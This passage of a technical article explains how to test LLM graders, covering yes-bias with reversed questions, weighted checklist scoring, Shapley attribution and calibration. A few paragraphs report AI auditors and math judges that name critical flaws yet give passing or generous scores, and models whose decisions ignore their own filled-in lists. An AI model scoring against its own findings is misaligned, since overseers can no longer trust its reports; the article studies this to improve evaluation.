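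The first part of this is sound, but the comparison for "Do you disagree?" is wrong because it sets the number of noes, which here mean "valid", against the number of times the model chose "void" on the neutral question. The table, calculated from Braun's counts, compares answers with the same meaning. It shows how many of the 3,394 English answers meant the first option ("valid" in the example), and the lean across the agree and disagree questions.

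| Model | Neutral | Plain yes/no | Do you agree? | Do you disagree? | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 2,279 | 1,390 | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 1,416 | 734 | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 2,557 | 1,605 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 1,289 | 269 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,417 | 1,476 | −0.02 |

On the disagree question, every model answered "no" less often than its neutral choices would imply, by 31% to 85%. Four of the five leaned towards "yes" across the pair. Under all the wordings, the models rejected the first option more often than they did on the neutral question. That looks more like harshness than a preference for a particular word. It could also come from the neutral question, which normally listed that option first and may have made it more attractive. The word "disagree" may also have suggested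 that something was wrong with the clause.

A control without the words yes and no makes this easier to work out. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, acting as survey respondents, whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. When the models answered with the letters K and L, whose meanings were swapped in half of the trials, they called 24.6% of the headlines positive. With "Is this headline positive?" the figure was almost the same, 23.2%. With "Is this headline negative?" it rose to 59.3%, because the models so often said no. L is −0.36, a clear lean towards no that was not visible from the direct question alone.

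Dull headlines may explain part of that lean toward "no". They are neither positive nor negative, so "no" is a natural answer to both questions, even though the instructions allowed only two categories. The models were also harsher in general when choosing between two categories than when using a six-point scale, on which they rated 39.9% of the headlines as more positive than negative.

The largest comparison found no direction of bias common to all the models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short logic questions about words such as "probably" and "might". The conclusion either followed from the premises or didn't, and the question was either direct ("Is it true that...?") or negated ("Is it false that...?"), the same two-by-two design as in the start-time example. They measured bias as accuracy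 on questions whose right answer is yes minus accuracy on questions whose right answer is no, averaging the two cells of each kind. When every answer is yes or no, this equals L averaged over the two kinds of conclusion.

Fifteen models leaned towards yes and 14 towards no, with leans ranging from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. The table gives the accuracy of five of them in each cell.

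| Model | Valid, direct | Valid, negated | Invalid, direct | Invalid, negated | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 87.8% | +0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% | 49.1% | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 76.2% | 87.0% | 24.8% | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 71.0% | 88.7% | 23.9% | −0.34 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 40.6% | 86.3% | 90.9% | 16.9% | −0.60 |

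The low figures for invalid conclusions with a negated question are partly due to the answer key. Knowing that somebody might come to a party doesn't make it true that they will probably come, but it doesn't make it false either. The key nevertheless counts yes as the correct answer to "Is it false that...?", so a careful model that answers no to both this question and the version without the negation appears to lean towards no. Asking "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" avoids the problem, and Gemma 4 31B scored about 100% on the questions about validity, compared with 85% on those about truth. The leans of the stronger models are therefore doubtful, but the disagreement between models is not, because L is still +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B and −0.46 for Granite on the valid conclusions alone.

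Hasan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and many of the 29 models are small. A current grader that reasons before answering may lean much less toward one answer. But testers can't assume which way a new grader leans, so they have to measure it.

### Whether reversed questions are simply harder

One objection to reverse-worded items is that they contain a negation, which models handle badly. An error on "Does the report not include the start time?" might then come from misunderstanding the question rather than from a tendency to answer yes.

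Hasan and colleagues compared two ways of negating the same questions. Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of yeses rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. It was probably answering the question in another sense. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that the shop is open?" invites agreement, and a yes means that the shop is open. Braun criticises earlier work for using "don't you agree" questions, which are ambiguous in the same way.

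Hasan and colleagues reply that negation is not the main source of the bias. They scored each model by its accuracy on yes questions or on no questions, whichever was lower, and found a correlation of 0.90 between the scores with and without the negated questions. This supports their claim less than it seems to, because the direct questions count towards both scores, which raises the correlation. Also, on direct questions alone, a model that says yes to everything can't be distinguished from one that accepts every conclusion.

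The two-by-two table is a better way to tell misunderstanding from yes-saying, because they produce different errors. Suppose a grader reads the evidence perfectly but overlooks the word "omit" in 30% of the reversed questions. It wrongly answers yes to those questions on the all-yes report, so L = +0.30, and no on the all-no report, so L = −0.30. A grader that understands the reversed questions less well and guesses evenly between yes and no gives the same pattern. A yes-sayer has a positive L on both reports.

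This also limits the use of L on unlabelled reports. If most real reports include most of the facts, a grader that overlooks reversals will appear to be a yes-sayer. The tester first needs to use the planted documents to rule out that the grader is overlooking reversals.

### Writing the reversals

The safest reversal uses an antonym and avoids "not".

| Direct question | Reversal with an antonym | Wording to avoid |
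|---|---|---|
| Does the report include the time the incident began? | Does the report omit the time the incident began? | Does the report not include the time the incident began? |
| Does it give the number of affected customers? | Does it leave out the number of affected customers? | Doesn't it give the number of affected customers? |
| Does it give a deadline for the repair? | Does it leave the repair without a deadline? | Is it not the case that it gives a deadline? |

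The two questions must also cover every case. Every report either includes a start time or omits it, but some reports are neither clear nor confusing. The people who check the answer key should therefore answer the reversed questions as well. If they answer no to both questions in a pair, the tester has to choose a different antonym.

Even a good antonym may make a question harder, so the tester should calculate H − F separately for the direct and reversed questions before combining them. In the example, both the yes-sayer and the generous grader have H − F = 0.60 with either wording. If a grader scores 0.60 on the direct questions and 0.30 on the reversed ones, the reversed wording is hurting its performance, and L will reflect both that drop and any lean. The two questions in a pair should go in separate calls, since a grader that sees its first answer may adjust the second to match.

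Asking both versions of all 20 questions about the ten documents takes 400 calls, which gives 100 verdicts in each cell of the two-by-two table. If the verdicts were independent, the yes-sayer's lean of 0.30 would have a standard error of about 0.04, so even this fairly small set would show it clearly.

A working checklist can also include reversed items. With direct questions only, the yes-sayer gives favourable verdicts on 95% of the items in the all-yes report and 35% in the all-no report. If half of the questions are reversed, the figures become 80% and 20%. This removes the bias towards favourable verdicts, but the grader still misjudges a fifth of the items, and a grader that always says yes would give every report 50%. The generous grader's figures stay at 95% and 35%, because its errors depend on what a question means rather than how it is worded.

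## Scoring a list of answers that is already filled in

To test scoring separately from reading, the tester gives the grader a filled-in list of 20 answers and asks for a score from 0 to 100. This takes much less preparation than a reading test, because the tester can change an answer without rewriting a report.

Many systems use ordinary code to turn the answers into a score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation when a model judges each item and code combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the model gets all the items with their weights and produces a single score. This saves developers from tuning weights by hand, but they can't look up the scoring rule and have to test for it.

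With explicit aggregation, the usual rule is a weighted share:

score = 100 × (total weight of the items with a yes) / (total weight of all items)

*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, uses this formula with weights that annotators chose. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric graders typically give every item the same weight, so the score is a count of yeses.

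### What a score has to do

On a checklist where yes is always the favourable answer, a scoring rule should meet three requirements:

- The all-yes list gets 100 and the all-no list gets 0.
- Changing one answer from no to yes never lowers the score.
- Two lists with the same number of yeses but different total weights get different scores, as the weights dictate.

*Aggregation as Unsupervised Learning and its Evaluation* (2021) defines an aggregation function as one that gives the lowest score when every input is at its lowest, gives the highest score when every input is at its highest, and never falls when an input rises. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, calls such a function symmetric if reordering the inputs doesn't change the result, and notes that symmetry is needed when the criteria are equally important. Counting yeses is symmetric, so it is the wrong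 rule when the questions have different weights.

Many different scoring rules give the all-yes and all-no lists the correct scores and produce no reversals. One gives 100 to the all-yes list and 0 to every other list. Another gives 100 to the all-yes list, 0 to the all-no list and 50 to every mixed list. We therefore learn almost nothing from the uniform lists about how a grader scores mixed lists.

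If some items describe faults, an all-yes list shouldn't get the top score. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, the score is the total points for the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total positive points available and limited to between 0 and 1. With 30 positive and 10 negative points available, an all-yes list scores (30 − 10)/30, or about 0.67. To test the top score, the tester should use a list that says yes to every merit and no to every fault. The lower limit can hide changes. An answer with 5 positive and 10 negative points scores 0, and still scores 0 if it earns 5 more positive points.

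### Two lists with 12 yeses

Suppose four items on the incident checklist matter most: the start time, the root cause, the number of affected customers and the repair deadline. Each has a weight of 6, and the other 16 items have a weight of 1 each. The weights total 40, so a yes on a heavy item adds 15 points to the score and a yes on a light item adds 2.5.

List A has a yes on all four heavy items and eight light ones. List B has a yes on 12 light items and none of the heavy ones.

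| List | Yeses | Score by weight | Score by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 12 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| All no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A grader that only counts the word "yes" scores the all-yes and all-no lists correctly. It also adds five points for each extra yes, so its score never falls when it should rise. But it gives A and B the same score, although their scores should be 50 points apart.

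A grader might also apply the weights only partly. If it gives A 66 and B 51, the gap is 15 points instead of 50, which matches a score that is 30% weighted and 70% plain count. The prompt has to state the weights for this test, because otherwise the grader has to guess which items matter and there is no correct gap to compare against.

Ignoring the weights may make little difference to average accuracy. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared weighting schemes on the same criteria and verdicts. No scheme was consistently better, and one alternative gained just 0.27 percentage points with one judge. However, even the simplest scheme used importance scores from 1 to 5, so the result doesn't show that plain counting would do as well.

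An average can also obscure the few lists where the weights matter most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a response that misses a critical criterion can regain the lost points by satisfying easier ones. Under the weights above, omitting the root cause lowers the score by 15 points, as much as omitting six minor facts. With plain counting, it lowers the score by 5, the same as omitting one minor fact. If a report without a root cause should fail regardless of what else it contains, even a weighted scoring rule needs a separate condition for that item.

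Code can also get the weights wrong if the grader gives each item a probability instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that items with equal weights can then change the total by different amounts. For example, a grader might give the start time 0.95 when it is present and 0.05 when it is missing, but give the repair deadline 0.70 and 0.40. Including the start time then raises the total three times as much as including the deadline.

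### Checking single changes

There are about a million possible lists of 20 yes/no answers, so the tester has to sample them. One way is to start with the all-no list and change the answers to yes one at a time, in random order, until every answer is yes. Ten random orders give 200 single changes to check and at most 192 different lists.

Some scores will fall by chance, because a model may score the same list differently on different runs. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, allow for this with a tolerance, ε. One of their tests adds a belittling passage to a neutral text and requires that:

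new toxicity score ≥ old toxicity score − ε

The tolerance matters especially for items with low weights. If a list's score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Changing a no to a yes on an item worth 2.5 points will then seem to lower the score about 19% of the time, even if the grader follows the weights on average. Averaging ten runs per list reduces this to about 0.3%. Repeating runs is more useful here than in a reading test, because the tester wants to know the grader's usual score for one list.

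In SANE, an AI agent designs tests for a particular judge from six general requirements, including that scores move in the right direction and that the judge uses enough of the scale (dynamic range). Ludwick and Hsiao tried it on judges of five qualities, including toxicity and faithfulness to a source. Of 77 validated groups of tests, 31 revealed a fault, but some of these faults may be noise because a group needed only one failed case to count and each judge scored each text only once. The evidence is better for the faithfulness tests, whose pass rates ranked 11 judge models in nearly the same order as human labels did (a rank correlation of 0.85).

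Only 57% of SANE's planned test cases were valid. Some tests didn't suit the judge, and some of the rewritten texts didn't contain the intended change. Filled-in lists largely avoid the second problem because the edit changes only one word.

### Does the score follow an edited list?

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models base their decisions on lists they have written. They treated the list as a mediator, a step through which the input affects the decision. A model first read an input, filled in a list and gave a decision. The researchers then edited the list, kept the input the same, and placed the edited list at the start of the model's reply as though the model had written it. The model added only the decision. In every task a fixed rule turned the list into a decision, so each edited list had one correct decision.

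| Dataset | Task | What they edited | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade answers to chemistry questions | True/false items on a checklist | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Check factual claims | Yes/no answers to questions about the claim | 178 |
| TabFact | Check statements against a table | A query that looks up the relevant cells | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a short program returns | A value in a step-by-step trace of the program | 788 |

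If the model's list was right, they introduced an error. If it was wrong, they substituted the correct list. They then calculated:

- F_ID, the share of cases in which the original decision matched the model's own list;
- F_Strong, the share in which the original decision matched the original list and the new decision also matched the edited list;
- Δ = F_ID − F_Strong, the share in which the decision matched before the edit but not after it.

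The table gives averages for the 12 models, calculated from the paper's results. The last column is Δ divided by F_ID, which is the share of initially consistent cases that the edit broke.

| Dataset | Matched before (F_ID) | Matched after | Matched both times (F_Strong) | Gap (Δ) | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points | 28% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points | 35% |
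| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points | 25% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points | 51% |

The paper gives a typical gap of 18 to 23 points on three of the four datasets, which matches the averages when the largest model, Qwen3-235B, is left out. The gap on TabFact is small mostly because the models' decisions rarely matched their queries in the first place. When they did match, edits broke the match about as often as in chemistry.

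Larger models followed the list better in chemistry but not reliably in fact-checking. The chemistry gap was 10 points for Qwen-3 32B and 6 for Llama-3.1 70B, while their fact-checking gaps were 35 and 22. Somov and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a model needs the list. In fact-checking, a model can often work out the verdict from the claim and the evidence. Without a list, the models got 82% of the fact-checking verdicts right on average, but only 27% of the chemistry grades.

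The prompts may also explain part of the difference. The chemistry prompt defines the grade as the number of true items, while the fact-checking prompt only requires a verdict "based on the filled checklist". The prompts also include worked examples, but a model could still have misjudged which verdict an edited list implied.

The models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected errors. The difference is hard to interpret because the corrections were all on cases where the model's own list had been wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

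The gap fell below three points for most combinations of model and dataset when the models could pass the list to a tool, a small program that worked out the decision. On chemistry, two of the smallest models, Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B, still had gaps of 26 and 18 points. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation. For the programming task, though, they take the same kind of improvement as evidence that capable models had ignored the trace and worked out the answer from the program. The improvement alone can't show which explanation is right, because the tool both does the calculation and stops the model from substituting its own answer.

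Either way, it is better to compute the sum in code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of grading for legal exams, recommends that the examiner decide how points convert to grades and that code apply the conversion.

Telling the models to trust the list had mixed effects. With the strongest instruction, Qwen-3 32B's F_Strong on fact-checking rose from 50% to 76%, but Qwen-3 8B's fell from 31% to 21%. Training Qwen-3 8B to follow edited lists raised its F_Strong from 52% to 73% in chemistry. In fact-checking, the same training raised the share of decisions that matched the model's own list from 72% to 93%, but F_Strong stayed at about 30%, which means a model can agree with its own list nearly every time without relying on it.

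These experiments cover only part of what a scoring test needs. Somov and colleagues flipped entries in the lists but did not test uniform lists. The correct chemistry grade was a plain count, so ignoring weights would not have hurt a model's results. All 12 models were open models, the Qwen models had their reasoning mode switched off, and every model had to answer immediately after the list, with no intermediate steps. A current model that reasons first can presumably add up eight answers correctly.

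Such mistakes are easy to miss. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen-3 8B marked four of eight chemistry items true and gave a grade of 6. The paper describes the list as supporting a 6, but under the rule in the prompt the grade should be 4.

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) later found a similar mismatch between list and score in a grader that wrote its own list of faults. They planted five flaws in each of 23 structured research records and had an AI auditor review them. One flaw was a claim in favour of an approach that the record listed as a dead end. In 22 of the records, the auditor reported this flaw as a critical problem but still gave a 3 or 4 out of 5 on the relevant scale, where the scoring guide called for a 1 or 2. Liu and colleagues recommend calculating the scores from the list of findings.

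Judges of mathematics do this too. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university-level proofs, reports that the judges often identified substantial flaws and then gave a passing or overly generous score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) includes two cases in which a judge named the student's key error and still gave too high a mark. According to *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), the RULERS grading system is designed to prevent this by calculating scores from a locked checklist whose answers the model's free-form reasons can't override.

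### Scoring the text instead of the list

A grader that has both the report and the list can ignore the list and score the report. If the list is accurate, both methods give about the same score, so the score doesn't show which one the grader used. To find out, the tester has to make the list and the report disagree, and the uniform documents are well suited to this.

| Report | List | Score if the grader uses the list | Score if the grader uses the report |
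|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | All yes | 100 | 100 |
| All yes | All no | 0 | 100 |
| All no | All yes | 100 | 0 |
| All no | All no | 0 | 0 |

Only the two pairs in which the list contradicts the report show how much each one affects the score. If the grader gives 70 to the all-yes report with the all-no list and 30 to the all-no report with the all-yes list, the list accounts for about 30% of the score and the report for the rest.

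The tester should also run both lists without a report. If the grader then gives 100 and 0, it can do the scoring, and the report must have caused the change. If its scores are still wrong, the problem is in the scoring itself. The tool experiment did not separate these two explanations.

A uniform list creates the largest possible contradiction but also the most obvious, so a grader might accept a list with one wrong answer and reject one with 20. The tester can add lists with one, five and ten wrong answers to see where the grader stops following them. Even one wrong answer on a heavily weighted item should move the score by 15 points.

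Ignoring a list that contradicts the report can be reasonable. If all 20 answers are wrong, someone has probably attached the list to the wrong report or swapped the yes and no columns. And if the instructions ask for a score for the report, a report with none of the 20 facts deserves a low one regardless of the list. In their chemistry prompt, Somov and colleagues told models to fill in the checklist strictly from the student's answer, so a model that kept its original grade after the edit was arguably still following instructions.

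The prompt therefore needs to make clear whether the filled-in answers or the report takes priority. For example, it could tell the grader to score the answers as given and report separately whether they match the report. A correct grader would then give the all-yes list 100 and warn that the report contains none of the facts. If nobody needs the warning, it is simpler to leave the report out of the prompt.

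### When an all-yes list looks careless

Even without the report, a grader may have reason to doubt an all-yes list, because someone may have ticked yes for every question without reading any of them. The MMPI's consistency scales address this problem. A careful grader might then give the list a middling score.

Suppose that 2% of the people who fill in the checklist tick yes for every fact without reading the list. The other 98% answer accurately, and 1% of their reports contain all 20 facts. Out of 10,000 lists, 200 are all yes through carelessness and 98 because the reports are complete, so about two-thirds of the all-yes lists are careless. If the reports behind the careless lists contain 12 of the 20 facts on average, and every fact has equal weight, the best estimate of the score for a report with an all-yes list is about 73 out of 100.

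In this example, a list with 19 yeses can't come from someone who ticked every box, so the best estimate for it is 95. Changing the last no to yes lowers the estimate to 73, because an all-yes list could come from such a person. This drop is reasonable, even though it breaks the rule that an extra yes never lowers the score. That rule applies when the grader has to score the answers as given, not when it has to judge whether they are true or what probability they warrant.

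If a grader gives an all-yes list 75, the tester can look for the reason by adding a sentence such as "Two inspectors checked every answer against the report." If the score rises to 100, the grader had probably lowered it because the answers might have been wrong. If it stays at 75, the grader may rarely give scores near the top of the scale. The added sentence is also useful with the all-no list, since someone could tick that column carelessly too.

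Sometimes an all-yes list is impossible. The RiceChem checklist in one of the paper's examples has separate items for explaining a relationship correctly and explaining it partially, and the prompt forbids marking both true. The highest valid grade is therefore 7, although the prompt gives the range as 0 to 8. Before using an all-yes or all-no list, the tester should check that a real report could receive those answers.

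### Which checks decided the verdict

A score alone doesn't show which answers produced it. With a weighted sum, it is easy to work out each answer's contribution from the filled-in list, because each yes adds its own weight. Of List A's 80 points, 60 come from the four heavy items and 20 from the eight light ones.

Dividing responsibility for the verdict is harder when a single no fails the whole report. If three checks get a no, any one of them would have been enough. Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the checks. If they are added to an empty checklist in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail when the first check with a no is added, and that check is counted as responsible. If k checks have a no, each of them comes first in 1/k of the possible orders, so each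 gets a 1/k share of the responsibility. Checks with a yes never change the verdict and get no share.

Their worked example has four checks, A to D, and five reports.

| Report | Correct verdict | Checks with a no | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Fail | A | A: 1 |
| R2 | Fail | A, B | A and B: 1/2 each |
| R3 | Fail | B, C, D | B, C and D: 1/3 each |
| R4 | Pass | D | D: 1 |
| R5 | Pass | none | none |

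A check's share in failing a report counts as credit if the report deserved to fail and as blame if it deserved to pass. Check A has a credit of 1.5, B has 0.83, and C and D have 0.33 each. D also has a blame of 1 for wrongly failing R4. Deleting A would let R1 pass, because no other check catches it. Deleting D would let R4 pass, as it should, without letting through any report that deserved to fail. Deleting either B or C would change no verdict, but deleting both would leave only D to catch R3, so the shares need recalculating after each deletion.

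A check with no credit may still be useful, since the labelled reports may not contain the flaw it is meant to catch. The method also assumes that the verdict on one check doesn't depend on the other checks in the list, which seems roughly true for these graders. Between 2.1% and 3.5% of answers changed when the same check appeared in a longer or shorter list, compared with up to 3.2% when Asgari and colleagues reran an identical list.

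Together, the 92 model-written checks wrongly failed 34 of the 36 correct security reports, while the 72 hand-written checks wrongly failed one. When language models revised the checklists without seeing any labels, they deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 were the only check to catch some flawed report, and just two had contributed to failing a correct one.

Under this rule, uniform lists don't help tell the checks apart. An all-no list gives each of the 20 checks a 1/20 share of the failure, however important the check is, and an all-yes list has no failure to divide. Lists with a single no are the most informative.

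The 1/k formula works because the rule is known. When a model produces the score, the tester can estimate Shapley values from the ten random orders that lead from the all-no list to the all-yes list. An item's value is the average change in the score when its answer changes to yes, and the 20 values add up to the all-yes score minus the all-no score. A grader that follows the weights should have values near 15 for the heavy items and 2.5 for the light ones, while one that counts yeses will have values near 5 for all of them. If each score varies by 2 points between runs, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 from that noise, which is small enough to tell these two graders apart.

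## What the patterns can say about calibration

Some graders have to state a probability instead of a score, such as how likely a repair described in an incident report is to last a year. These graders can be sensitive without being calibrated, or the reverse. A grader is sensitive if its estimate changes with the evidence. It is calibrated if its estimates match how often the repairs actually last, so that about 70% of the repairs it rates at 70% do.

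In a hypothetical set of 1,000 repairs, half have thorough reports and half have poor ones. Of those with thorough reports, 80% last a year, compared with 40% of those with poor reports, so 60% last overall.

| Grader | States after a thorough report | States after a poor report | Sensitive | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 99% | 1% | yes | no | 0.294 |
| Base rate | 60% | 60% | no | yes | 0.240 |
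| Well informed | 80% | 40% | yes | yes | 0.200 |

The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the repair lasts and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time requires no knowledge of repairs and scores 0.25. The overconfident grader scores worse than that, even though it always tells thorough reports from poor ones.

The base-rate grader's 0.24 is the best score a grader can get without reading the reports. Separating the two kinds of report improves the score by 0.04, the average squared distance of 80% and 40% from 60%. The overconfident grader gets this improvement, but its probabilities are 19 and 39 points off, which worsens its score by 0.094.

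Testing on the uniform documents would reverse the ranking of these two graders. The overconfident grader would give the all-yes report 99% and the all-no report 1%, which looks excellent. The base-rate grader would give both 60% and fail. It should fail a test of reading, even though its probabilities are better than the overconfident grader's.

### Why invented documents can't measure calibration

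The tester made up the incident, so there was no real repair to last or fail. If a grader reads the all-yes report and gives the repair a 99% chance of lasting, no outcome can show that the figure is too high or too low. The tester could decide that the repair lasted, but would then be choosing how often repairs last as well as what the report says.

A few real cases wouldn't help much either. Suppose ten incidents have all-yes reports and all ten repairs last. One grader gave each repair a 99% chance of lasting, and another gave each 90%. If the true chance were 90%, all ten repairs would still last 35% of the time. The probability of an unbroken run of successes drops below 5% only at 29 repairs.

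Invented documents can reveal contradictory probabilities. If a grader gives a 70% chance that the repair will last the year and, in a separate call, a 50% chance that it won't, at least one figure must be wrong. But a grader can avoid all such contradictions and still be badly calibrated, as the overconfident grader would be if it gave a 99% chance that the repair will last and a 1% chance that it won't.

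### The probability that a pattern warrants

It is possible to calculate the right probability for a pattern of answers, given enough assumptions. Bayes' theorem says that the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. Suppose each item has a two-thirds chance of a yes if the repair will last and a one-third chance if it won't. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a no has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Suppose also that the prior odds are even and the items are independent, meaning that once you know whether the repair will last, one answer tells you nothing about the others. Then:

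odds = 2^(number of yeses − number of noes)

| Yes | No | Odds | Probability | Probability if the likelihood ratio is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% | 97.5% |
| 15 | 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 86.1% |
| 13 | 7 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 15 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% | 13.9% |

The 98.5% for 13 yeses and 7 noes surprises most people, because the list looks fairly even. The seven noes cancel seven of the yeses, and each of the remaining six yeses doubles the odds. With equal weights, 65 out of 100 is the right score for this list, but 65% would be much too low as a probability.

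The prior matters too. If only 1% of such repairs last, the same 13 yeses and 7 noes give odds of 64 to 99, or a probability of 39%.

The table also assumes that the answers are correct. If they are an LLM grader's verdicts, each one is weaker evidence. The lenient grader, with H = 0.95 and F = 0.35, answers yes to 75% of the items when the repair will last (2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.35) and to 55% when it won't. A yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.55 = 1.36, and a no has a ratio of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. If the grader's errors are independent, 13 yeses and 7 noes give odds of 0.92 to 1, or a 48% probability that the repair will last, compared with 98.5% when the answers are correct. The probability is close to 50% because 13 is midway between the 15 yeses that the grader gives on average when a repair will last and the 11 it gives when one won't.

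### Items that repeat one another

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions because several checklist items often cover nearly the same thing, such as whether the report identifies a root cause, explains the failure and names the faulty part.

Suppose the 20 items are four groups of five, and the items in each group repeat the same fact. An all-yes list then contains four pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, so the odds are 2⁴, or 16 to 1 (94%). A grader that treated the items as independent would overstate the odds by a factor of 65,536. If three groups are all yes and one is all no, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, whereas treating the 15 yeses and 5 noes as independent would give 99.9%.

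Answers come in fives under this model, so a list can't have 13 yeses. If each answer instead matches its group's fact 90% of the time, 13 yeses can occur, but the count no longer determines the probability. The warranted probability is 91% when the yeses are spread 4, 3, 3 and 3 over the groups, but 54% when they are spread 5, 5, 2 and 1.

The claim that a grader should output 99% only makes sense given a prior, a likelihood ratio for each item and an account of how the items depend on one another. The tester can put all of these in the prompt, so that each list has one right answer. The test then measures whether the grader can calculate it.

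### Two bags of poker chips

Psychologists were comparing people's probability estimates with Bayes' theorem in this way in the 1960s. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) reports an experiment with ten bags of 100 poker chips, some bags mostly red and the others mostly blue. In one version, the mostly red bags held 70 red chips and 30 blue, and the mostly blue bags held the reverse. Five students knew these proportions and the number of bags of each type. They saw 20 chips drawn from one bag, each returned before the next draw, and after every chip they estimated the probability that the bag was mostly red.

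Each red chip multiplies the odds by 70/30, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, 8 red chips and 4 blue ones give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. A split of 15 to 5, as in the skewed document, gives odds of about 4,800 to 1.

When the chips warranted an estimate above 99.9%, the students said between 80% and 90%. Edwards called this conservatism, and found he could fit the estimates well by assuming that the students raised the likelihood ratio to a power below 1, or that they treated the bags as closer to half and half than they were.

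A follow-up with 15 students compared three ways of answering. The table shows the bag mixture that would have made each group's estimates correct, and what that mixture implies for 8 red and 4 blue chips.

| How the students answered | Bags they seemed to assume | Implied estimate for 8 red and 4 blue |
|---|---|---|
| Divided 100 washers between two pegs | 55/45 | 69% |
| Stated odds aloud | 56/44 | 72% |
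| Set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds | 57/43 | 76% |
| Bayes' theorem | 70/30 | 97% |

Asking for odds helped a little, so people's reluctance to give probabilities near 0 or 1 was only part of the cause. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013), a partial reprint of a 1968 chapter, Edwards mainly blames the way people combine evidence. People understand what one chip means, but they need two to five chips to shift their opinion as far as one chip should.

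With 60/40 bags, seven of the ten students who answered in odds simply gave the ratio of red to blue chips. For 8 red and 4 blue, that ratio is 2 to 1, or 67%, but the correct probability is 84%. A grader could easily make the same mistake by answering 65% because 13 of the 20 answers are yes.

People aren't always too cautious. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966), conservatism shrank as each chip became less informative, and in another of the 1965 experiments people overreacted to nearly worthless evidence. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares ChatGPT with people, reanalysed two later experiments that used bingo cages instead of bags and found that people were on average close to Bayesian. In one of them, people saw six balls and only chose a cage. Someone who is 70% sure of a cage when the balls warrant 97% will still choose it,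 so a choice can't reveal this kind of conservatism. But people in the other experiment stated probabilities, so the difference from Edwards's results must have some other cause as well.

### A test that does measure calibration

The two-bag experiment compared estimates with a theorem, and its sequences would have been unsuitable for a comparison with frequencies. In the follow-up, the experimenters kept only sequences that looked typical of the bag, so by the last chip the evidence always favoured the right one. Anyone who correctly said 97% would have been right every time and looked underconfident. Hand-picked test documents have the same problem, so a calibration test has to draw its cases at random:

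1. A program decides with a virtual coin toss whether the repair will last.
2. For each of the 20 items, it draws a yes with probability 2/3 if the repair will last and 1/3 if it won't.
3. The grader gets the filled-in list, or a report assembled from the matching passages, along with the probabilities used in the first two steps. It states the probability that the repair will last.
4. After 1,000 such cases, the tester compares the stated probabilities with the outcomes.

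In one comparison, the tester groups the estimates into bins, such as 60–70%, and checks what share of the repairs in each bin lasted. The expected calibration error is the average gap between each bin's mean estimate and that share, weighted by the number of repairs in the bin. The base-rate grader has an expected calibration error of zero, so the tester should report the Brier score too.

To show what the test can find, the table gives long-run results on some of the possible lists for a grader that states the share of yeses as its probability.

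| Yeses out of 20 | Share of all cases | Grader states | Repairs that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 6.2% | 55% | 80% |
| 13 | 9.2% | 65% | 98.5% |
| 15 | 7.3% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.015% | 100% | 99.9999% |

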